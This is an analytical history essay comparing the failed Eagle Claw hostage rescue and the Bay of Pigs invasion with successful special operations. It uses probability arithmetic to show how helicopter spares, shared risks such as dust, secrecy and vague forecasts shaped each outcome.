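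Shortly before midnight, men in a pickup truck would shoot the sentries outside the embassy with silenced pistols. Eighty soldiers would then climb the nine-foot wall, and the assault would start when an explosion opened a gap in it. The planners allowed 45 minutes for this. They expected the nearest Iranian armoured unit to need 90 minutes to respond, and gunships circling overhead would hold off anyone who arrived sooner. Meanwhile, the helicopters would have to start again after standing idle in the hills all day.

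The plan had some slack. Beckwith could delay the assault by up to 40 minutes, and if too few helicopters started, the others could make several trips to the airfield. But once the force had left Desert One, it would have nowhere to refuel if it had to return the same way. If the Iranians discovered them after that, the soldiers would have to escape overland to Turkey or Afghanistan, and they carried false passports and Iranian cash for the purpose.

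Nobody knows the chance of passing each stage. If it had been 90% for every stage, the whole plan would have had a 39% chance of success, and at 95% it would have had a 63% chance. According to The War Zone, the Pentagon expected 15 hostages and 30 soldiers to die even if the rescue succeeded.

### The night of 24 April

Eight RH-53D helicopters, a type the navy used for minesweeping, took off from the *Nimitz* on the evening of 24 April. About two hours later, the crew of Helicopter 6 saw a cockpit warning that a rotor blade might be about to fail. They landed in the desert, checked the blade, confirmed the warning and abandoned the helicopter. Helicopter 8 picked them up and flew on.

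About an hour later, the formation flew into a cloud of suspended dust. The helicopters came out of it but soon entered a second cloud, larger and denser, and lost sight of one another. Several of Helicopter 5's flight and navigation instruments failed there, and its pilot decided it was unsafe to continue and turned back to the *Nimitz*. He was then about 25 minutes from clear air and 55 minutes from Desert One.

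The other six helicopters reached Desert One between 50 and 85 minutes late. Helicopter 2 had a partial hydraulic failure after fluid leaked through a cracked nut and a pump failed. The crew had no spare pump, and even with one they could not have finished the repair and the next flight before daylight. That left five usable helicopters, and the planners had decided beforehand that the mission needed six. Beckwith recommended aborting the mission. The task force commander, Major General James Vaught, passed this to Washington, and President Jimmy Carter agreed.

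Eight men died and five were injured during the withdrawal. One helicopter had to move so that another could refuel for the flight back. Its rotors threw up so much sand that the pilot could judge his position only by an airman standing in front of him. When the airman stepped back from the flying sand, the pilot thought his helicopter was drifting backwards, moved forwards to compensate and hit a C-130 full of fuel. With ammunition exploding around them, the survivors abandoned the other helicopters and left in the remaining C-130s.

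### Knowledge that did not reach the crews

Somebody on the American side had information that might have kept two of the three lost helicopters going. The RH-53D's rotor blades are hollow and filled with nitrogen, and a drop in pressure may mean a crack or only a leaky valve or seal. The Holloway group found that the navy's RH-53Ds had flown 38,216 hours by the end of 1979 without a cracked blade. Workshops had examined 210 blades, 43 of them because of a pressure warning, and all were sound. The manufacturer had calculated in 1974 that even a cracked blade would last about 27 hours at 120 knots, and the US Air Force then allowed its own crews to fly for up to five hours after a warning if they kept to 130 knots or less.

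Helicopter 6 was roughly three hours from Desert One and could have reached it within the air force's limit, though the next leg would have used most of what remained or exceeded the limit. But its pilots were marines, and closely related helicopters had suffered 31 cracked blades and three crashes. The pilots followed normal procedure. The same warning had come on during training, but nobody had researched it and briefed the crews on the results.

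The dust was harder to foresee. That night's forecast did not predict it, there were no weather stations along the route, and satellite pictures were of little use in the dark. But the mission's forecasters knew dust was possible. A 1970 government survey had a table showing how often suspended dust occurred in different parts of Iran in each month, and the forecasters included it in the plan's weather annex. The helicopter pilots told the Holloway group that nobody had warned them about the dust.

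The forecasters had no direct contact with the pilots. To keep the plan secret, an intelligence officer carried weather information to the training sites, so the pilots could not question the forecasters and the forecasters did not hear what the pilots needed to know. *Disaster at Desert One* (Valliere, 1992) states that the C-130 crews knew of the danger, but the Holloway group found that they did not. The group thought direct contact probably would not have changed the outcome. A warning would have prepared the pilots for dust, but it would not have told them where that night's cloud ended.

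The crew of the leading C-130 had flown ahead and knew where the dust stopped and that the sky over Desert One was clear. The Americans had secure ways of passing this on, but the helicopters were flying in radio silence. The pilot of Helicopter 5 later told investigators that he would probably have continued if he had known. He was defending a much-criticised decision to turn back, but his claim is plausible. A pilot without working instruments needs to see the ground, and he had no reason to expect to see it again soon.

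Under the plan, silence meant that all was well, so once the formation broke up, nobody could tell from silence whether the other helicopters were in trouble. The leader had turned back out of the first dust cloud and landed. Over a radio that the other crews couldn't hear, he told Vaught he thought the mission could continue, and was ordered to go on. He did not know that Helicopter 6 was on the ground in the desert or, later, that Helicopter 5 had turned back. For all he knew, the others were ahead of him, or had seen him turn and followed him back towards the carrier.

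If Vaught had known early how bad the dust was, he might have recalled every helicopter and tried again on a later night. But the commanders didn't learn how many working helicopters they had until the last ones reached Desert One, by which time a second attempt was no longer possible.

### How many helicopters were enough

The planners first thought they needed four helicopters, then six, then seven, then eight. The assault force had grown from about 80 men to 120, and warmer spring air was reducing the weight each helicopter could lift. Eight helicopters would have included ample spares for the original force, but the added men used up that spare capacity.

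In January, the planners wanted seven helicopters to take off, six to reach the refuelling site and five to reach the hiding place, which allowed for one loss on each leg. An eighth would stay in reserve on the carrier. Eight days before the mission, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on a White House briefing, Carter and his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, agreed to send eight instead of seven. They decided against sending more because a larger force might have lost the element of surprise.

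The Holloway group calculated that an unconstrained planner would probably have wanted at least 10 helicopters under wartime operating rules, 11 in the most likely case, and up to 12 based on peacetime maintenance records. The *Nimitz* could have carried a few more helicopters than it did, and Desert One had enough fuel for at least ten.

The value of spares depends heavily on how reliable each helicopter is. Suppose that each has the same chance *p* of arriving fit to continue, and that one helicopter's fate has no effect on another's. If *n* take off, the chance that at least six arrive fit is

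P(at least 6 of *n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from 6 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* helicopters from *n*. For eight helicopters at 70%, the chance of exactly six is 29.6%, of exactly seven 19.8% and of all eight 5.8%, which adds up to 55%.

| Helicopters launched | Chance that at least six arrive fit, at 70% each | At 90% each |
|---|---|---|
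| 7 | 33% | 85% |
| 8 | 55% | 96% |
| 10 | 85% | 99.8% |
| 11 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 12 | 96% | over 99.9% |

Sending eight helicopters was sensible if each was 90% reliable, but at 70% the chance of at least six arriving fit was little better than even. Nobody knows the true reliability. Five of the eight, or 63%, arrived fit, but one flight is a tiny sample. At 90% reliability, three or more would have failed only about 4% of the time, so either the Americans were very unlucky or the true figure was lower.

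The planners had checked their choice of eight helicopters against 18 months of maintenance records for the whole RH-53D fleet, and the records seemed to support it. According to an annex to the secret version of the report, which Holloway sent to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in July 1980, the choice was a mistake because eight helicopters carried more risk than the planners and the Joint Chiefs had been led to believe, and a larger force could most likely have continued the mission. If the annex is right, the mission failed partly because of an overestimate of the helicopters' reliability that could have been corrected before takeoff.

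### Why the dust makes the calculation too hopeful

The formula assumes that the helicopters fail independently. This is reasonable for a leak from a cracked nut, since a leak in one helicopter makes a leak in another hardly more likely. But every helicopter on the route had to fly through the same dust, which could cause several of them to fail.

Suppose that half of all nights are clear and half are dusty, and that each helicopter has a 90% chance of arriving in working order on a clear night and a 50% chance on a dusty one. The average is still 70%. These invented numbers illustrate how a shared danger reduces the value of spares.

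| Helicopters launched | Independent failures, 70% each | Shared dust, 70% on average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55% | 55% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% |
| 12 | 96% | 81% |

With eight helicopters, the two assumptions happen to give the same answer. But three more helicopters add 37 percentage points if failures are independent and only 20 if the same dust affects them all. On clear nights the extra helicopters are hardly needed, and on dusty nights many of them fail along with the rest. Someone who tested the fleet in good weather, or who looked only at the average, would overestimate how much the extra helicopters help. The storm in the earlier example, which stops every aircraft, is the extreme case of shared failure.

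The actual dust was less severe, since six helicopters got through it. It caused neither the blade warning nor the hydraulic leak, which came from a cracked part. It reduced the number of helicopters mainly by making Helicopter 5's instrument failure a reason to turn back. The Holloway group concluded that six fit helicopters would have reached Desert One if there had been no dust, or if one more helicopter had kept working despite it.

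The dust also made every helicopter late, and more helicopters would not have changed that. The planners had calculated that usable darkness would shrink to nine hours and 16 minutes by 1 May. The helicopters needed eight hours, and the plan allowed one hour for delays. The last helicopter arrived 85 minutes late. So even with six working helicopters, the force might have had to give up for lack of darkness, or might have flown on and reached its hiding places after sunrise. The Holloway group thought that arriving after sunrise could have left the Americans in a more serious situation than the one they were in.

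A spare helicopter can replace one with a bad pump, but a problem that affects every helicopter, such as dust, needs other remedies. A C-130 could have flown the route about an hour ahead of the helicopters and reported the dust. The planners had rejected a scouting flight because one more aircraft overhead might alert people on the ground. C-130s, which were much better equipped for navigating at night, could instead have slowed down and led the helicopters in. The planners had not considered that, because they were confident of clear weather. The group judged that such guides would most likely have brought Helicopter 5 to Desert One. In the dust, they would have helped more than another helicopter, because its pilot couldn't have seen either.

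### What secrecy bought and what it cost

The rescuers had to surprise the guards, who might otherwise kill the hostages or move them. The Holloway group accepted this and was reluctant to call the security measures too strict, but it concluded that the measures had prevented many things that could have improved the chances of success.

The planners considered asking a few experienced outsiders to criticise the plan but decided against it, because every extra person might leak information. They reviewed the plan themselves, though outsiders might well have asked what would happen in bad weather. As far as the review group could discover, nobody ever issued a complete written plan, so the Joint Chiefs had to judge it from oral briefings, without the staff who normally help them.

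Secrecy was also one reason the whole force never rehearsed together. Eleven days before the mission, crews practised the Desert One refuelling with two C-130s and four helicopters. On the night, more aircraft were present, and their engine noise made it hard to talk, even by radio. Commanders wore no identifying markings. Some helicopter pilots later said that they did not know who was giving them orders, and when they were told to leave their helicopters and board the C-130s, they first had to find out whether the man giving the order had the authority. The group thought that better control on the ground would have reduced the confusion without changing the outcome.

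The mission stayed secret until the Americans had left Iran, though at times it came close to being exposed. In *Jimmy Carter*, his account in *Time* magazine, Carter recalled that a former British officer working for the Sultan of Oman noticed the American planes in Oman and reported to London that they were carrying supplies for Afghan fighters. Carter had to send an envoy to tell Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher their real purpose. Within minutes of the first landing at Desert One, a bus with 44 people aboard, a fuel truck and a pickup came down the road beside the landing site. The Americans stopped the bus and set the fuel truck on fire, but the truck's driver escaped in the pickup. There is no sign that he told the authorities what he had seen.

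The helicopter figures give a rough idea of when the extra secrecy of a smaller force justified the higher risk of having fewer than six working helicopters. At 70% reliability with independent failures, going from eight helicopters to eleven raises the chance of having at least six from 55% to 92%. The three extra helicopters are then worth adding unless they cut the chance of keeping the secret by more than about 40%. That threshold falls to about 4% at 90% reliability, and is about 26% if dust affects all the helicopters together, as in the second table. A planner who trusted the optimistic maintenance figures therefore had good reason to stop at eight, and the decision looks poor mainly because those figures were probably wrong.

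Nobody can say how much the extra helicopters would have endangered the mission's secrecy. The Holloway group believed that a more precise security plan would have allowed most of its proposals without harm. But the only evidence is that the strict measures worked, which doesn't show whether looser ones would have failed. The case for using the radio is easier to make, because secure channels existed and, according to Valliere, the planners had overestimated Iran's ability to intercept signals.

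### Whether the mission could have succeeded

The Holloway group concluded unanimously that no single action or omission had caused the failure, and that none of its alternatives, even combined, could have guaranteed success. But nothing could have guaranteed the success of a plan like this one. The report's more useful finding is that several changes, such as more helicopters, guide aircraft or a radio message to one pilot, would each have improved the odds of getting past Desert One, and some of them probably would have been enough.

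Colonel James Kyle, the air force officer in charge at Desert One, insisted in a memoir quoted by The War Zone that the force never had fewer than seven flyable helicopters. He thought that Helicopter 6 should have flown on and that Helicopter 2 could have managed with one hydraulic system. He was harshest about Helicopter 5, whose crew broke radio silence to tell the *Nimitz* that they were returning but had not used the radio to ask about the weather ahead.

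Kyle's case is strong for the blade but weaker for the hydraulics. A helicopter with a damaged control system would have had to carry a heavy load for at least two more hours. If it had come down, the others could not have taken its passengers without throwing out equipment, and a search-and-rescue team could not have arrived until at least 30 hours after the mission began. When Brzezinski later asked Beckwith what would have happened if they had gone on with five helicopters, Beckwith replied that he would not have been there to tell him.

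The group called the mission feasible and the best plan available, and described its overall chance of success as good. It also wrote that the chances of success in the later stages, which were never carried out, were "essentially a matter of conjecture", because Iranians would have been reacting by then. These statements are hard to reconcile, since those stages made up most of the plan. Everything that went wrong on 24 April happened before any Iranian had tried to stop the mission.

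## The Bay of Pigs invasion, Cuba, 1961

A covert American plan to overthrow Fidel Castro collapsed in less than three days at the Bay of Pigs, on the south coast of Cuba. Castro had taken power in 1959 and was drawing closer to the Soviet Union. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruited, trained and armed a brigade of Cuban exiles, and Richard Bissell, the agency's deputy director for plans, ran the project. The brigade landed on 17 April 1961. By the afternoon of 19 April it had run out of ammunition, and Castro's forces captured most of its men.

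The plan depended on large numbers of Cubans turning against Castro once the exiles were ashore, and the people who approved it never established that this would happen. Bad weather and broken machines had little to do with the defeat.

### From guerrillas to an invasion

President Dwight Eisenhower approved the project in March 1960, with a budget of $4.4 million. In *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (1961), the CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, described the original plan as a slow, secret build-up of guerrillas inside Cuba, led by exiles whom the agency would train and smuggle in. Such a plan can survive the loss of a few teams because the sponsor can send more.

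The first supply drop by air, in September 1960, ended with the capture and execution of an agent the CIA had high hopes for. Castro was receiving large arms shipments from the Soviet bloc. In November, Bissell's staff ordered the training camp in Guatemala to retrain all but 60 of its 400 or so recruits as conventional infantry. The project eventually cost more than $46 million.

This change meant that the plan's greatest uncertainty, whether Cubans would rebel, would be resolved only after the landing. Guerrillas would have tested it gradually. In Kirkpatrick's words, the invasion had to "take the place of an organized resistance which did not exist".

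By early 1961 the CIA planned to land at Trinidad, a small city on Cuba's south coast. The final plan kept the same six stages but changed most of their details.

| Stage | Trinidad plan | Bay of Pigs plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret training | Exiles train in Guatemala and embark mainly in Nicaragua | The same |
| 2. Destruction of Castro's air force | Heavy air strikes just before and during the landing | A small strike two days early, another at dawn on the day |
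| 3. Landing | Around dawn, beside a city, with paratroops in the hills | At night, on a thinly populated coast, with paratroops inland |
| 4. Holding a beachhead | Hills for defence, and mountains nearby for a retreat | A swamp for defence, an airstrip, and mountains 80 miles away |
| 5. Provisional government | Exile leaders fly in and ask for recognition | The same |
| 6. Uprising or outside help | Townspeople and nearby guerrillas join first | Volunteers first have to cross the swamp |

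John F. Kennedy, who became president in January 1961, rejected the Trinidad plan on 11 March because it looked too much like a Second World War landing. He wanted a quieter operation at a site with an airstrip that could take B-26 bombers, so that air strikes could appear to come from rebels on Cuban soil. Within days the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Harvard case study (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Bay of Pigs the best of the new sites but still preferred Trinidad, and that senior civilians overlooked that preference.

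The CIA called the new site safer, which was reasonable for the landing itself, since few people lived there and Castro's army could cross the swamp only by a few roads. But the swamp would also keep volunteers from reaching the brigade and trap it there. At Trinidad, a beaten brigade could have retreated into the Escambray mountains and fought on as guerrillas. Nobody told Kennedy that this was no longer realistic, and on 8 April he still thought the men could "melt into the mountains".

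The wish to hide America's role also weakened the air strikes. Bissell and the Joint Chiefs wanted one massive strike to coincide with the landing, while Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wanted none until the brigade held an airstrip. They compromised on a small strike two days before the landing and a second at dawn on the day itself. Someone posing as a defector from Castro's air force would claim credit for the first. Kennedy then told Bissell to keep the first strike "minimal". The original plan had called for sixteen bombers, but Bissell sent eight, according to Kirkpatrick, or six, according to Bates and Rosenbloom. The CIA estimated from photographs that they had destroyed half of Castro's air force. Bates and Rosenbloom put the certain losses at five aircraft out of 29.

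The defector's story was discredited within hours, when a reporter noticed that tape covered the muzzles of his guns and that his bomber had a metal nose, while Castro's had plastic ones. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had already repeated the story there in good faith. On the evening of 16 April, Kennedy took Rusk's advice and cancelled the dawn strike, too late to stop the landing.

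The small early strike therefore harmed two later stages of the plan. It caused political trouble that led Kennedy to cancel the second strike, which was meant to destroy Castro's remaining planes. It also prompted Castro to arrest tens of thousands of suspected opponents, who might have joined an uprising.

### The landing and the ammunition

Kennedy asked Maxwell Taylor, a retired general, to investigate. Taylor's panel, the Cuba Study Group, included Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, and the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, so it was not independent of either side in the later quarrel. In *Immediate Causes of Failure of the Operation Zapata* (1961), the panel started with the shortage of ammunition and worked backwards to explain the defeat.

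The exiles fired too freely, as troops in their first battle often do, but the panel thought the loss of supplies at sea far more serious. On the first morning, Castro's aircraft, including T-33 jet trainers whose importance the planners had not appreciated, knocked out two freighters, one of them carrying ten days' reserve of ammunition. The other ships fled, and one was 218 miles south of Cuba when the US Navy intercepted it. The CIA had put no Americans aboard the freighters, so its officer in charge of the ships could not control or find them. When one ship finally returned and transferred its ammunition to smaller craft, they did not have time to reach the beach and unload before dawn.

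Kirkpatrick put the brigade's strength at 1,511 men. About 1,400 of them faced some 20,000 of Castro's troops. Bates and Rosenbloom report 114 dead and 1,189 captured, and a small rescue party picked up 26 more. That accounts for 1,329 men, and some of the rest of the brigade probably never got ashore. Four American airmen also died.

The operation met plenty of ordinary friction. Before the landing, a machine gun broke loose from its mounting on one ship and killed a man. A marker light short-circuited and began flashing early, which attracted a militia patrol. CIA analysts had mistaken coral reefs in aerial photographs for seaweed and cloud reflections, and several boats sank on the reefs. The brigade still got ashore, but faulty outboard motors did more harm because they slowed the unloading of one of the freighters that Castro's aircraft then hit. If the exiles had kept control of the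 air, though, they could have unloaded the ships later.

### "A fair chance"

Soon after he took office, Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to review the plan. Their *Military Evaluation of the Cuban Plan*, dated 3 February 1961, said that timely execution had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, who led the review, later said he had expected readers to take this as "not too good".

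The number behind the phrase comes from an interview Gray gave the journalist Peter Wyden about fifteen years later, according to Friedman's *War and Chance* (2019). Gray told Wyden that the Chiefs had put the odds of success at about three in ten, and he was still troubled that he had not insisted on using figures. The number rests on his memory, and *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a forum post, mentions a version of the story in which he meant 25%. In either version, he thought failure was much more likely than success.

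Readers of the evaluation interpreted "fair chance" in incompatible ways. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, recalled understanding that the plan would probably fail, but he thought it was the best opportunity the United States would get. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps and a member of the Chiefs' circle, said that the plan should have accomplished the mission. Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed it. Some sixty years later, participants in a forecasting workshop assigned "fair chance" probabilities from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, twice what Gray said he had meant.

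The assessment also became more optimistic as officials passed it on. In a briefing paper for Kennedy on 17 February, the CIA quoted the Chiefs' "fair chance" but itself concluded that the brigade had a "good chance" of overthrowing Castro, or at least of starting a damaging civil war. In the week before the landing, Bissell told Robert Kennedy that the operation had about a two in three chance of success. He added that failure was almost impossible, because the men could always become guerrillas. By then the planners had moved the landing away from the mountains and reduced the air strikes, which should have lowered the odds.

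If the Chiefs had given a numerical probability, Kennedy would at least have known that they were not endorsing the plan. He might still have gone ahead, as McNamara's reasoning shows. If Gray's 30% is right, the defeat is no evidence that the Chiefs forecast badly, since a plan with that chance of success usually fails.

The summary phrase that officials quoted from the Chiefs' evaluation hid the plan's weak stages as well as its overall odds. The full evaluation covered most of what later went wrong. The Chiefs judged that the brigade would probably achieve initial military success, but that without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. They called the supply arrangements "marginal at best" and noted that only 18 of the brigade's 826 soldiers had supply duties. They also warned that the air strikes could fail if the CIA was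 wrong and Cuba had jets, though their own list of Cuban aircraft included none.

The Chiefs' staff had learned about the brigade from a briefing on 31 January, and in their review the Chiefs acknowledged that they were judging its fighting ability from "second and third hand reports". At the Chiefs' suggestion, three officers then spent four days at the camp in Guatemala. They put the odds against surprising Castro at 85 to 15 and thought the invasion would fail without surprise. Taken literally, this limited the chance of success to 15%, before accounting for the risks at the beachhead or in the uprising. The Chiefs nevertheless reported that they expected initial success.

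Surprise was one of the stages that worked. Four months before the invasion, Cuban agents filed a report on the Guatemalan base (National Security Archive, 2026). They counted about 48 bombers, roughly three times the real number. Castro knew that exiles were preparing to attack, but the ships reached the coast without alerting his forces.

Nobody outside the project was responsible for judging whether an uprising was likely. According to Kirkpatrick, the Joint Chiefs later said they had relied on the CIA's assurances that many insurgents would join the brigade at once. The CIA defended the plan by citing the Chiefs' approval. Each treated the other's confidence as independent support, although the Chiefs' confidence depended on the CIA's claims.

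### What the planners believed about people

For a White House meeting on 29 March, the CIA prepared a paper on the support it expected inside Cuba. Bates and Rosenbloom report that Bissell insisted at the meeting that the brigade could count on the "active support" of a quarter of the population, which would have been well over a million of Cuba's roughly seven million people. Two weeks later, in its last planning paper, the CIA counted nearly 7,000 insurgents, in small, badly armed groups spread over three regions. The agency had arms ready for 30,000. Kirkpatrick thought even the 7,000 were little more than potential insurgents.

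Other officials had reached gloomier conclusions. According to a chronology quoted by the A-Mark Foundation, Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, told Dulles on 27 January that Castro would probably grow stronger with time. Kent's board, which did not know that an invasion was coming, expected Castro to lose popularity but thought that his security forces would more than make up for it. In late March, the intelligence report *Government Action Against Opposition Forces in the Escambray Mountains* (1961) described the guerrillas there as reduced to one group, which had probably split into small bands that were out of contact with one another.

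Inside the project, a small unit under Jack Hawkins, the marine colonel building the invasion force, interpreted such reports. Kirkpatrick thought officers so deeply involved could not have judged objectively whether a landing would set off an uprising. He wanted disinterested analysts to make that judgment.

Secrecy then made the uprising less likely. To protect the date of the landing, the CIA did not tell the resistance inside Cuba. Kirkpatrick remarked that even 100,000 members could hardly have risen without warning. The last stage of the plan depended on people the planners could not trust with it. Telling them would have risked losing surprise, but without notice they had no chance of staging a coordinated revolt.

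The exiles, for their part, wrongly believed that Kennedy would send American forces to help them. On 12 April he announced that American forces would not intervene in Cuba under any conditions, but the exile leaders and their CIA contacts took this for misdirection. CIA trainers had told the brigade that American ships would be close by to help. On the second night, with defeat near, the brigade's commander refused an offer to evacuate his men. The next day he sent messages asking why help had not come.

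The CIA also tried to have Castro murdered before the invasion, with the help of the Mafia. This plan, too, depended on people. According to a summary by the agency's director of security, which the National Security Archive posted in 2026, intermediaries passed six poison pills to a Cuban official, who got "cold feet".

### Blaming the CIA, or blaming Washington

Kirkpatrick blamed the CIA. He thought it too easy to blame the cancelled air strike, because a better-run project might never have left the president to decide such a question at the last minute. The project had no senior full-time commander, and its air operations belonged to a separate division in a distant building. Of the 42 officers in its main operational jobs, 17 were ranked by their home divisions in the bottom third of their grade. On the evening of 16 April, Rusk invited Bissell and Charles Cabell, the CIA's deputy director,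 to telephone Kennedy and argue for the strike. They declined, although Hawkins and the project's chief had warned Bissell that cancellation meant disaster. Cabell did make the case to Kennedy at about four the next morning, according to Bates and Rosenbloom, but Kennedy refused.

In his reply of January 1962, *An Analysis of the Cuban Operation*, Bissell argued that perfect organisation would not have saved a brigade that had lost control of the air. He traced that loss to decisions made in Washington: to use obsolete bombers, to fly from a base more than 800 miles from the target, to ban American aircrews, and to allow too few strikes. He also argued that the brigade was defeated too early to show whether Cubans would have joined it. But he conceded that the planners had probably misjudged the odds, that the exiles' 17 aircrews might have been too few even if the dawn strike had not been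 cancelled, and that the strike would not have been certain to destroy Castro's air force.

The CIA historian Jack Pfeiffer (2016) largely took Bissell's side in *Bay of Pigs Volume V*, a draft that was more than 25 years old when the agency released it. He accused Kirkpatrick of setting out from the start to blame Bissell, Dulles and the officers under them. Pfeiffer had strong loyalties himself, and in the CIA's volume on the Taylor inquiry he dismissed Wyden as a "worshipper of John F. Kennedy". Whatever Kirkpatrick's motives, his most damaging evidence came from the planners' own papers, in which they never claimed to control an organised resistance.

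The Taylor panel's findings support Bissell on the immediate cause of the defeat. Castro still had aircraft, so the ships left and the ammunition ran out. But the panel also held the CIA responsible for failing to explain to Kennedy what cancelling the air strikes would do.

The two explanations concern different stages, so both can be right. Bissell is right about why the brigade lost in three days, but Kirkpatrick better explains why the plan was poor. Suppose that full air strikes had a 50% chance of winning control of the air, that the brigade then had a 70% chance of holding out for a few weeks, and that this had a 20% chance of setting off a successful uprising. These invented numbers give the plan a 7% chance (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2). Cancelling the air strikes reduces that to almost nothing, which makes the cancellation the obvious cause of defeat. But restoring them only brings the chance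 back to 7%, while it would be 35% if a successful uprising were certain to follow once the brigade held out.

Hawkins's change of mind supports this reading. On 13 April he told Washington that he shared the brigade's confidence that it could overthrow Castro, and Robert Kennedy later said that this message did more than any other paper to persuade the president. On 5 May, in a post-mortem also posted by the National Security Archive, Hawkins wrote that cancelling the strikes had "doomed the operation". But he recommended against further covert attempts to depose Castro because he believed only open American force could do it. If he was right, the brigade very probably could not have overthrown Castro in April even with the strikes.

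The political decisions were all meant to let the United States deny its part. The Taylor panel attributed the old bombers, the distant base, the ban on American pilots and the absence of Americans on the freighters to this aim. The need for deniability thus weakened several stages of the operation at once, as the dust did in Iran. But the American press had been reporting on the training camps for more than three months, and Kirkpatrick called plausible denial "a pathetic illusion". Bissell agreed that the restraints had achieved little. The restrictions on aircraft and crews protected only the secret of American sponsorship, which was already public, whereas secrecy about the time and place of the landing was worth protecting because it gave the brigade the advantage of surprise.

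The journalist Tad Szulc, in *Anatomy of a Failure*, contrasted the invasion with the landings of the Second World War, which could fail even when officers planned and carried them out carefully. He thought misleading intelligence and disregard for political realities had doomed this one from the start. The invasion also differed from Operation Eagle Claw, in which one more working helicopter might have let the rescuers go on from Desert One. More bombers would have kept the Cuban exiles supplied for longer, but the Joint Chiefs had already said that even a supplied brigade would eventually lose unless Cubans rose up or reinforcements came.

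The errors also differed in how easy they were to detect. No forecaster in 1980 could have said where the dust over Iran would end that night. In 1961 the CIA already had reports that Castro's police were breaking up the resistance, and an analyst with no stake in the invasion could have concluded that no organised force was waiting to join it. It was harder to know whether a successful landing would have inspired new resistance. Each Cuban's decision whether to rebel would have depended partly on whether he expected others to, and the CIA could not have learned from any report what people had not yet decided.

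## Intricate operations that succeeded

Some raids as intricate as Operation Eagle Claw have succeeded, even after serious breakdowns. William McRaven, a US Navy SEAL officer who later commanded the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, offered the best-known explanation in a 1993 master's thesis, which became the basis for his book *Spec Ops*. In May 1940, 69 German commandos defeated 650 Belgians inside Eben Emael, the largest fortress of its time. McRaven begins the book by asking how such a victory was possible, given Clausewitz's view that defence is the stronger form of war and that attackers overcome it mainly by numbers.

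### Relative superiority

McRaven argues that a small force can win if it quickly gains *relative superiority*, a decisive advantage over a larger or well-defended enemy. At Eben Emael the Germans arrived by glider, attacked with shaped explosive charges and gained this advantage within five minutes, though the Belgians fought on for another day. A force can also gain it before any fighting. In 1942 the British rammed an old destroyer full of explosives into a dry dock at Saint-Nazaire, in German-occupied France. McRaven thinks they gained relative superiority when the ship was still two miles away, because by then the Germans could no longer stop it.

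McRaven plots each mission's probability of completion over time. *Why Special Operations?* (Schroden, 2020) reproduces the general form of the curve, which starts low, jumps when the force gains relative superiority, and then climbs to completion. McRaven calls the space above the curve the *area of vulnerability*. The longer a force takes to reach the jump, the larger this area is and the more harm friction can do.

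Nobody can measure such a probability during a raid, so the curve reflects an analyst's judgement, but arithmetic supports the idea behind it. If every hour in enemy territory carries a 2% chance of a mishap that ends the mission, a force that stays for 26 minutes has less than a 1% chance of one, while a force that stays for 30 hours, roughly what Eagle Claw's plan required, has a 45% chance. Real risk isn't spread so evenly. McRaven points out that the moment of gaining relative superiority is often the most dangerous, because defences get tougher near the target.

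McRaven found six principles in his cases: simplicity, security, repetition, surprise, speed and purpose. Each is meant to shrink the area of vulnerability. A simple plan has fewer stages that can fail. Security hides the plan and makes surprise possible, so the enemy has to improvise. Repetition means realistic rehearsal, which exposes mistakes while they do little harm. Speed shortens the time the force is exposed. Purpose means every man knows what the mission is for, so he can still act sensibly when the plan breaks down.

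The principles conflict with one another. Eagle Claw's commanders never rehearsed the whole force together, partly for security, and so sacrificed repetition. McRaven claims only that the principles reduce friction to "a manageable level" for a short time, and he relies on courage and persistence to overcome the rest. When Luigi Durand de la Penne, an Italian frogman, attacked the battleship *Valiant* in Alexandria harbour in 1941, his manned torpedo sank into the mud and his partner passed out and floated to the surface. Freezing in a torn suit, he spent forty minutes moving the torpedo into position by himself.

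### Eight hand-picked raids

McRaven built the theory on eight operations. Six are from the Second World War: Eben Emael, Alexandria, Saint-Nazaire, the rescue of Benito Mussolini from an Italian mountain, the British midget-submarine attack on the battleship *Tirpitz*, and the American rescue of prisoners at Cabanatuan in the Philippines. The other two are the raids on Son Tay (1970) and Entebbe (1976). He chose attacks by forces trained and equipped for one vital target, and he notes that all eight had "virtually unlimited resources and national-level intelligence". According to Sandboxx's *Spec Ops*, he set out to learn why selected successful missions had worked.

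Picking successful raids to study is a reasonable way to find a hypothesis, but it can't give a success rate. If McRaven had drawn eight raids at random and all had succeeded, a true success rate of 50% would be hard to believe, because the chance of that result would be only 1 in 256. But he didn't draw them at random, and if commandos had attempted 200 such raids and succeeded in one out of five, he would still have had 40 successes to choose from.

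Successes alone also cannot show that the six principles work, because failed raiders may have followed them just as often. Suppose 90% of successful raiders had rehearsed thoroughly. If 90% of the failed ones had too, rehearsal made no difference. If only 30% of the failed ones had, and successes and failures were equally common, then raids with thorough rehearsal succeeded 75% of the time and the others about 13%.

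Scholars have practical reasons for preferring famous raids. James Kiras observes in *Special Operations and Strategy* that "great raids" are overt and short, so there is often plenty of well-defined source material. Another filter operates before the raid takes place. Schroden argues that leaders choose a special operation when they judge it less risky than a conventional attack or doing nothing. If they judge at all well, the raids they launch have better odds than the ones they turn down. (Datasets of many operations suffer from selection effects too.)

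Most critics, Schroden reports, also say that McRaven explained only *direct action*, meaning short attacks to seize, destroy or recover something. Ciprian Clipa, a Romanian special forces officer, adds in Small Wars Journal's *Book Review* (2025) that the principles can sound too deterministic and may leave too little room for luck, better technology and the enemy's mistakes. He also thinks the theory gives little help with operations that last for months. McRaven accepts this limit and says that special operations are poorly suited to holding ground. By that standard, holding a beachhead at the Bay of Pigs until Cubans rose up was the wrong kind of task for a small force of exiles.

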